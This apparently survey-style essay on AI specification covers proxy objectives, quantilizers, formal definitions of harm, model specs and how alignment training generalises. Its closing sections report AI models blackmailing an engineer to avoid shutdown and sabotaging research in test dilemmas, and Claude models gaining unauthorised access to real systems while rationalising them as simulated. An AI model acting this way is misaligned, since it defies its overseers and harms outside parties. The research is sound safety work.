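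The amount of information depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how likely each one is to be attainable. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and that people want a safe result 99% of the time. The objective must then contain at least

(1 / 10⁻⁹) × D(0.99 ‖ 0.001) ≈ 9.8 billion bits

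of information about what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the information needed to raise the chance of safety from 0.1% to 99%, about 9.8 bits. The factor of a billion arises because the agent needs a long list of alternatives, since nearly every safe outcome it knows about will turn out to be unattainable.

That comes to about 1.2 gigabytes, which would be manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

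It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, much as Nayebi's bound relies on unrelated objectives. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that grouping would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They still assume that the value of one group gives no information about the value of another, but a system that learned that people in Leeds hate blackouts could guess that people in Lyon hate them too.

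If the assumptions hold, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to write out human values in advance, whether in code or through a fixed set of training data. It is less of a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, QACI and assistance games, because the proof assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, whereas under these proposals the agent learns what to pursue partly by studying people. The result also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as Nayebi's rule that an agent must wait for approval.

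### Updating the objective

Designers may be able to avoid the loss by changing the proxy before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work with objectives that list at most two attributes at a time. At each step, the designers list the attributes where extra resources would add the most and the least value. The system must leave all other attributes unchanged.

Suppose the recommendation site has 8 of revenue, 4 each of engagement and diversity, and 2 of well-being, for a total of 18. An extra unit of resources adds the most value when it goes to the scarcest attribute. The designers therefore list revenue and well-being first, and the system moves both to 5.83, which raises the total to 19.66. Next they list revenue and engagement, and then well-being and diversity. After three rounds every attribute is at 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible, even though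 each objective listed only two of the four attributes.

Keeping the omitted attributes unchanged helps even without updates. If the site starts with 2 of each attribute and the system may change only revenue and engagement, those two rise to 6.78 each and the total reaches 17.6 instead of 14.1. In the model, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. Nayebi's low-impact objective has the same problem.

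Without such a restriction, updates may come too late, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute between updates for a tiny gain on a listed one. In the worst case, the designers can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system doesn't waste resources, and require it to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

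Neth objects that this method requires designers to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. Designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", requires them only to notice when things are getting worse, stop the system and look for a better proxy. Even this can be difficult, because the harm may take years to appear. Managers may also wrongly blame the agent if a pandemic raises deaths in the hospital just as the agent improves care.

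Some failures may also stay hidden until the system is powerful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for AI agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes four ways proxies fail and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. In the last, another agent exploits the proxy and has a reason to behave well until testing is over, so designers who rely on early warning signs would miss it.

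The results on updating support the view that people should be able to correct an AI system, since the method would fail if the agent blocked changes to its objective. They also support specifications that an ethics committee or legislature can amend. They count against any plan that depends on one final objective. Leake's QACI proposal, for example, allows no updates because the AI acts only once.

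### Optimising less

Another way to make an imperfect proxy safer is to optimise it less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that does this, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that must make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. If the system always chooses the most profitable plan, it might well choose one that causes a crash.

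A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, a collection of plans that people consider fairly safe. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. Suppose the hospital's agent draws on 10,000 plans that human managers might propose. One of them scores best because it falsifies the waiting list. A maximiser would choose it, but a quantilizer with q = 1% picks from the top 100 plans and has only a 1% chance of choosing it.

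A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn at random from that distribution. *when to use quantilization*, an essay about Taylor's proofs, explains why quantilizing achieves the highest proxy score of any policy with the same limit on how much more likely a plan can become.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a similar guarantee for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In its simplest setting, the agent can stay in any state. If at most 0.1% of the states show a false reward, a quantilizing agent loses at most about 0.06 on average, where rewards range from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, ordinary agents can lose nearly everything, because they may settle in a state with a false reward.

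Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If the hospital's agent made 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of picking the fraudulent plan, it would have about a 63% chance of picking it at least once. The base distribution is also hard to justify. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from. Somebody has to decide which managers' past plans to include in the distribution, which raises Gabriel's question again about whom the agent should learn from.

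Developers more often limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the right amount of restraint can make even a proxy with very little information better than none. This result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, doesn't identify the right amount. Cross and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Thomas Kwa and others that a common penalty for moving too far from the earlier model does not solve the problem if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough.

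Restraint also makes a system less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad plan for making advanced AI safe, rejects a general limit on the amount of optimisation as unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would weaken all of the agent's planning. It presents limiting the type of optimisation as more promising. For example, an agent can be restricted to optimising one step at a time, relying on an overseer's approval to judge the longer-term effects. In experiments, this prevented language models from exploiting their rewards through multi-step plans.

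If people are willing to accept less useful behaviour in return for safety, limited optimisation weakens the argument that a specification must contain all human values. This helps Dalrymple's proposal and Nayebi's, which both accept that trade-off, but not a hospital whose competitors use unrestricted agents.

### Specifications that a system can satisfy

The theorems on omitted attributes assume a score that always rises with more of each listed attribute. They do not apply to the bounded specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues want, because a system can satisfy such specifications completely.

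Suppose that the designers of the recommendation site ask for at least 6 of revenue and 6 of engagement, and nothing more. Reaching those levels uses 72 of the 100 units of resources. Diversity and well-being could then be as high as 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5, or as low as 0, for a total of 12. Such a specification removes the pressure to sacrifice what it leaves out, which is what makes omissions so dangerous, but it still allows those things to be lost.

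Another theorem by Cross and colleagues suggests that such specifications also tolerate more error. Suppose people rate half of the 1,048,576 states of the large railway junction as perfect, and the others at two or more lower levels. For the agent's values to be catastrophic, it would have to misjudge every perfect state and at least one of the others. Otherwise it would still give its top score to some perfect state and might choose it.

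This is less reassuring than it seems, because Cross and colleagues call values catastrophic only if every method of optimisation leads to disaster. Suppose an agent correctly gives a perfect score to every perfect state, but also gives one to a single crash. If it chooses at random among the states it scores as perfect, the chance of a crash is about one in 524,000. But if it breaks ties by saving electricity, and the crash uses the least, it will choose the crash every time. A satisfiable specification therefore gives better protection when the agent has no second goal to pursue among the states that satisfy it.

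A system that meets every listed requirement may still violate unlisted ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a training method can satisfy all the requirements in a sample at once, but it leaves open how many a designer must list before the system will meet the rest too. It warns that many near-duplicates can leave important parts of a task unspecified. A thousand clauses about allocating beds might not stop the hospital's agent from lying to nurses. More prohibitions would improve Dalrymple's list only if they covered dangers that the existing ones missed.

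## Whether safety can be defined without contested values

A short list of prohibitions reduces the pressure on an AI system to sacrifice whatever the list omits. It is also politically attractive, because people who disagree about what makes a good life might still agree about what is unsafe. But some critics argue that harm, risk and impact are already moral concepts, so designers who specify only safety still take sides in moral disputes.

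### The claim that no neutral line exists

An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off, but somebody has to decide what counts as worse off, and compared with what. Risk has the same problem, because it is the chance of a bad outcome. Even impact, which sounds more neutral, requires the designers of a low-impact agent to choose which changes matter. If the critics are right, every definition of safety depends on such decisions, and a framework with no explicit theory of value still relies on an unexamined one.

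In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call the value judgments within safety rules a hidden value system. Hardly anyone objects when an AI system refuses to help build a bomb. The same system may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which implies that its safety rules don't treat the suffering of farm animals as a harm. Its developers may not have noticed that they made this decision.

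There is some evidence that researchers leave such decisions unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 commonly cited alignment papers chosen from an initial set of 576. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. One paper they quote explicitly assumes that researchers can avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first solving hard questions about human values, an assumption the critics doubt.

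The percentages are approximate, since the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The sample is also skewed towards preferences, because Smart and colleagues built it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback. And they studied how researchers treat *value*, not harm. Their results show that researchers often neglect the question, though it may still have a good answer.

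A dispute over face recognition supports the critics more directly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) trained Amazon's Rekognition service on public arrest photographs and then searched for members of Congress. The service wrongly matched several members to the photographs, and 40% of those members were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a task.

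Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by protection. Amazon meant protecting customers who use the service as agreed, while the ACLU meant protecting members of the public who had agreed to nothing. Better data on error rates would not settle whose protection should come first. Dobbe and colleagues compare such disputes to what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better but the difference between them still matters a great deal.

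Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* explains how a factual statement can contain a value judgement. "This training method makes the model less harmful" is a *mixed claim* because it reports an experimental result but depends on a view about what is harmful. Researchers could state the result conditionally, as "if harm means X, this method reduces it", but Dung finds that they rarely do. A formal definition of harm makes the conditional form easier to write, because anyone who uses the definition has to supply the disputed choices as explicit inputs.

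### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses an example to show that survival rates do not measure harm. Suppose that half the patients with some disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but only Treatment 2 kills any of them.

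| Of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

An agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues capture this preference by defining the expected harm of an action a as

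harm(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

Here U(a) is how well a patient fares under action a, and U(ā) is how well the same patient would have fared under a default action ā, in this case no treatment. The maximum prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. If an agent subtracts λ times the harm from its ordinary score, any λ above 0 makes it choose Treatment 1.

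The size of λ is a moral choice. Suppose chemists improve Treatment 2 so that it cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. Out of every hundred patients, five who would have lived untreated now die, so the treatment scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, against 0.8 for Treatment 1. An agent with λ = 1 will switch to Treatment 2. An agent with λ = 3 will stay with Treatment 1, and 20 patients will die instead of 10.

The formula also needs facts that a clinical trial cannot provide, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with a drug that kills nobody who would have lived, and with one that kills 20 of every 100 patients treated, all of whom would have lived without it. The figure of 0.1 assumes that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and those who would not.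 Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that narrowing this range usually requires assumptions that no experiment can test.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action, as does Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix on harm. An event harms a person if they end up below that level and the fact that this event happened, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

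"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which covers cases where a second threat would have done the same harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Under that condition, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

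The same reasoning changes the count for Treatment 2. It kills 20 of every 100 patients, but the disease would have killed 10 of them anyway. The formula above counts only the other 10, while Beckers and colleagues' definition counts all 20 if the default is survival.

Their definition can even classify Treatment 1 as harmful. If the two drugs work independently, Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1. Once the model includes Treatment 2 as an alternative, the decision to give Treatment 1 counts as a cause of those 16 deaths.

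### Baseline, welfare and consent

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever uses the formula. If a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is Treatment 1, so the doctor's inaction was harmful. For a passer-by who does nothing, the natural default is inaction, so the passer-by merely failed to help. The patient dies in both cases, but only the doctor had a duty to act. Someone must therefore decide who has which duties before the formula can classify such cases.

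Choosing a default level of welfare raises the same problem. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be using different defaults. Beckers and colleagues consider this dependence on defaults an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree, but they offer no general method for choosing the default.

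Each group has also found cases that the other's definition seems to get wrong. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines by prescribing a drug, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula yields no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is assuming a default of no treatment instead.

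Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample to their own definition of harm. An officer fails to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Under the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Suppose a self-driving car that is about to hit a stationary vehicle steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more severely. Bob compares it with a warning, which he thinks would have let him avoid both collisions. They can agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about whether the car should have had the option of warning him.

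The second choice is how to measure welfare. Sawant and Stensrud illustrate why this matters with invented figures for tuberculosis, in which two scales score six possible outcomes from 0 to 10. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, from death at the bottom to full recovery without side effects at the top.

| Option | What happens to patients | Average, first scale | Average, second scale |
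|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent TB | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant TB; 1/2 recover with side effects | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant TB; 1/6 recover without side effects | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The first scale favours strong antibiotics, and the second reverses the whole ranking, mainly because it scores latent TB as a fairly mild condition, at 8 instead of 5. With a suitable scale, a designer could put the three options in any order without changing the order of the six outcomes.

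Doctors might try to avoid using a welfare scale by counting patients, and adopt a new treatment if at least as many patients gain from the change as lose. They would then move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the comparisons form a cycle, like the votes of the hospital's ethics committee. The doctors could break the cycle by using Richens and colleagues' formula with the same default for every comparison, because each treatment would then get a single score. However, they would again need a welfare scale, and a reason for choosing that default.

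The formula does not include consent. Its inputs are a causal model, a measure of welfare, a default and, optionally, a list of causal paths to consider. Suppose two patients with the same prospects die in the same risky operation, but only one agreed to it. The formula assigns both the same harm unless the designers include consent in the welfare measure or change the default for patients who agree. Either way, they must decide what consent is worth and when it is valid. Dalrymple's proposal to define harm by the boundaries of persons needs a similar rule before it can permit surgery.

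### How a duty to avoid harm could favour extinction

Designers could settle all these choices and give a machine an ethical theory that puts avoiding harm well ahead of doing good. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that such a machine might still favour human extinction. Deontological theories, which hold that duties and prohibitions do not rest mainly on how good an act's consequences are, look like a safe choice for AI because many of them contain strong rules against harm.

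The argument begins with *moderate* deontology, which allows people to cause harm only when the benefits are dramatically greater:

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains.
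5. Having children is therefore wrong.

The fourth step does not require life to be miserable. If a machine gives pain five times the weight of pleasure, a life with 80 units of pleasure and 20 of pain scores 80 − 100 = −20, although it contains four times as much pleasure as pain.

A machine that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help anyone have children. Most deontologists think a prohibition governs each agent's own actions and does not permit killing one person to stop others from killing five. But D'Alessandro describes two ways such a machine could still threaten humanity.

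In one example, a machine might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies and create vast numbers of new beings. Some deontologists hold that an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a much larger one later. A machine that followed this rule could prefer disabling about 10¹⁰ living people to a high probability of helping to create 10²³ new ones.

The other is persuasion, which a rule against killing would not prohibit. The machine could try to convince people to stop having children, and it might only need to convince a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else.

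D'Alessandro examines three kinds of deontology, and the argument about births affects two of them. Under moderate deontology, the argument depends on weighing pain against pleasure. Contractualist theories ask what principles nobody could reasonably reject, and there the argument depends on consent, because a child cannot agree in advance to the serious harms that life involves. People would presumably reject any principle that led to extinction, but a machine certain of its reasoning could dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

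Non-aggregative deontology, which denies that many deaths are worse than one, is dangerous for a different reason. It cannot treat extinction as uniquely bad. One version uses a coin flip weighted by group size to decide which group to save. If the choice were between the extinction of humanity and the death of half of it, this rule would lead to extinction one time in three.

The argument about births depends on the machine counting every pain in a life as a separate harm, whereas Richens and colleagues' formula compares whole outcomes. If never existing is worth 0, creating someone whose life is good on balance does no harm under that formula. Suppose 95 of every 100 lives are worth +60 and the other five −60. The machine would favor a world without any of these people only if it gave harm more than 19 times the weight of benefit. But somebody still has to decide what never existing is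 worth, and whether to compare it with a life at all.

D'Alessandro does not claim that every plausible set of moral rules leads to disaster. He suspects that most people who found that their favourite moral theory condoned such risks would take this as strong evidence against it. Designers can't rely on a machine to do the same. His argument therefore counts against giving a machine a general duty to avoid harm and trusting it to work out the consequences, but it is much weaker against a specific rule that forbids killing everyone.

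Adding such a rule to a moral theory is not simple either. A ban on any chance of serious harm would forbid almost every action. Banning only actions whose chance of serious harm exceeds a threshold would let the machine act, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A threshold also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. For example, a machine forced to choose between a thousand deaths and extinction should clearly choose the thousand deaths, but the rule would forbid both options.

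### A clear core with disputed edges

The critics are right that safety is a moral concept, but that does not mean every judgement about safety is in dispute. Murder is a moral concept too, and although people disagree about whether it includes euthanasia, they agree that it includes poisoning a patient for an inheritance.

D'Alessandro relies on this distinction himself. He leaves open which harms are "undue" and considers only extreme ones, such as extinction. He writes that an AI system with a more than trivial chance of causing them "should count as unsafe on anyone's view". The bomb half of Laukkonen and colleagues' example is also uncontroversial. They concede that preventing harm has clearer success criteria than promoting human flourishing, and that people can broadly agree on those criteria.

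Designers could use formal definitions to find the core. They would calculate the harm of an action under every baseline, welfare scale and rule on consent that a reasonable person might hold, and include the action if it is harmful under all of them. A drug that kills every patient is worse than no treatment on any scale that puts death at the bottom. The choice between strong antibiotics and no treatment falls outside the core because the two scales rank these options differently.

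This method still requires a judgement about which views are reasonable. The philosopher David Benatar holds that it would be better if humanity became extinct, and sooner rather than later. If designers count this view as reasonable, the core no longer includes extinction as such. It could still include mass killing, because someone can welcome a future without people but object to a machine that kills those who want to live.

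### Whether the core covers the dangers

A machine that killed everyone with an engineered virus would fall well inside the core. Its victims would be worse off than they are today, and worse off than they could have expected to be. Their deaths would be a great loss on almost any welfare scale, and they would not have consented.

People who agree that an outcome is bad can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 1,000 people would fail all the industrial standards that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collected, while one with a one-in-ten-million chance would pass some and fail others. Some levels of risk are therefore also clearly unacceptable, but a developer who wants to deploy a fairly safe system may well be arguing about a level on which the standards disagree.

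Voluntary extinction is a harder case. If a machine persuades people to stop having children, nobody has to die early, and everyone may have agreed in some sense. D'Alessandro thinks this could still be a tragedy, just as suicide under social pressure is. But he admits it is hard to tell manipulation from honest persuasion when the speaker has superhuman skill. Slowly growing dependence on AI is similarly hard to classify because people might willingly accept every step.

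These disputed cases matter more for a powerful optimiser than for most human laws. If a specification forbids only the clear cases, the system's highest-scoring plan may lie just outside them. Designers can forbid the disputed cases too, much as Dalrymple's 80-decibel limit rules out some harmless music. For example, they could bar a system from trying to influence how many children people have, and most people would lose little.

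A wide ban of this kind is practical only where inaction is acceptable. The hospital's agent may harm a patient by operating, but measured against another baseline, it harms the same patient by leaving the disease untreated. If the agent had to avoid everything any reasonable person calls harm, it might have no permitted action.

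## Whether trained models supply the values a specification leaves out

A good doctor can avoid both reckless surgery and neglect without a list of forbidden acts, because she has judgement. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about such choices, and a current model usually gives a sensible answer when someone asks what a hospital should do. The designers of a framework might therefore not have to define harm or consent. They could write "do nothing to a patient that the model would classify as harm" and rely on the model's training for the rest. A full specification would then take much less work to write, but only if the model's answers are reliable enough to replace a definition.

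### Knowing human values and acting on them

Matthew Barnett began the debate with his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky and others had long treated producing a function that ranks outcomes as people would as a hard problem. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to being such a function. Someone who asked it whether a hospital should shorten its queue by refusing long operations would get an objection, with a reason in plain English that anyone could check. Barnett concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than the pessimists expected, but he did not claim that the rest was solved.

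Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a capable AI would understand people. His warnings were about getting human values into a machine's preferences, not its picture of the world. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same point ten years earlier in the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Similarly, a con artist may understand exactly what his victims want without caring about their welfare.

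This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding makes a machine safe, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. A framework can use a trained model only to judge plans that another system proposes. The model needs no goals of its own for this, as long as its judgments are accurate.

Optimisation pressure can make a judge's isolated mistakes dangerous. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, one misjudged state out of four was enough to cause a crash. A judge could likewise answer a million ordinary questions about hospitals correctly and still approve one bizarre plan, and a powerful optimiser would tend to find that plan. Barnett's observation therefore supports using learned judgement to review plans that people or modest systems propose, much more than it supports using that judgement as the target of an unlimited search.

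### Two documents that rely on the model's judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a prose document about how their models should behave, and both leave a good deal to the model.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it in training. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. The document still includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude to generally prioritise human oversight of AI over its own broader ethical views.

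OpenAI, by contrast, writes its Model Spec mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the model should do (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, bind everyone, and the rest are defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everybody.

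On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to intent, which resembles Christiano's intent alignment, is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

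The change is smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command and the "red lines", OpenAI's commitments never to let its models serve purposes such as mass violence, are basically the same. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI still gives its model principles of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that this difference has, if anything, grown.

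The new Spec also limits what the model may do with its understanding of people. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the Spec, should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, and it can raise these points. But it may not act on its guess about what the user would decide as if the user had already chosen. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. An agent that acted on his volition would give him box B. Under the new Spec, GPT should use the same understanding of Fred to tell him where the diamond is and let him choose.

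Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. If he is right, the model has the least guidance in the cases that require the most judgement. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects down to a level that users can explicitly override. Nayebi's scheme, by contrast, ranks low impact above the task whatever the user wants.

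### How prose differs from a formal specification

OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification yields a number that a verifier can compare with a threshold, whereas the Model Spec contains no world model and no threshold. A principle such as "act with care" has no definite consequences until someone interprets it, and when the system is running, the model it is supposed to govern does the interpreting. Retraining the model can also change what the principle means in practice, even if the text stays the same.

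Unlike a formula, prose can cover situations that nobody has described mathematically, and people without technical training can read it and object to it. OpenAI uses this second advantage to explain why it doesn't just tell the model to "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, which has objective standards of success, but it does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. People also could not debate where the limits should lie if OpenAI had not written them down.

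Without a proof, developers have to estimate compliance from samples. OpenAI tested several models on scenarios covering the Model Spec from before the reorganisation. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Because the tests include tone and personality, GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate doesn't measure its chance of causing harm.

Sampling is a poor way to show that something almost never happens. Suppose the hospital tests its agent in N independent scenarios and finds no serious violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so 1,000 clean tests show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and the scenarios would have to resemble the ones the agent will meet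 in use. A proof can give a much tighter bound, but it depends on an accurate world model.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation, so it matters a lot whether good behaviour in training carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

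They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the bait 22% of the time on average, and gave it different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Approximate size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
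| A larger set of such examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations that advise a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

Examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The advice conversations were the most efficient, although they were the least like the test because the person had the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduces misbehaviour on the test but not much elsewhere, so it can hide a problem that developers need to see.

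The way the researchers produced the advice conversations bears directly on Barnett's debate. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer itself, then revised it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. It could therefore already explain what a good agent would do, yet before this training it behaved badly in more than a fifth of the tests. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and acting well. But a small amount of training on the revised answers almost eliminated the misbehaviour, which is more encouraging than his argument would suggest. Training on unrevised answers left the rate at 19%, so the written document also made a difference. The model produced much better training data when it had the text to work from.

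In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they first learn from documents about different specifications. A specification can therefore influence how a model generalizes to cases its training never covered.

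Some results also suggested that the values belonged more to a character than to the model as a whole. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the later Claude Opus 4.5 still did. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

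Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who leads a related effort there to understand what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results from Kutasov and colleagues, which showed that the right kind of training can carry over to a very different test. They found that kind after others had failed, and nobody fully understands why it worked.

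### Recklessness in cybersecurity tests

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. None of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered, so the models had to work out for themselves that other organisations' systems were off limits.

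In an assessment published in September, Anthropic found two faults in how models behaved. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm.

Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A third, unreleased model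 stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic also describes a business test in which another model, Claude Fable 5, rationalised fixing prices after calling price-fixing unethical. Here too, the model could identify the relevant value but didn't act on it. But the models in these cases behaved more like an ambitious employee who convinces herself that a rule doesn't apply than like Yudkowsky's picture of a mind with alien preferences. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

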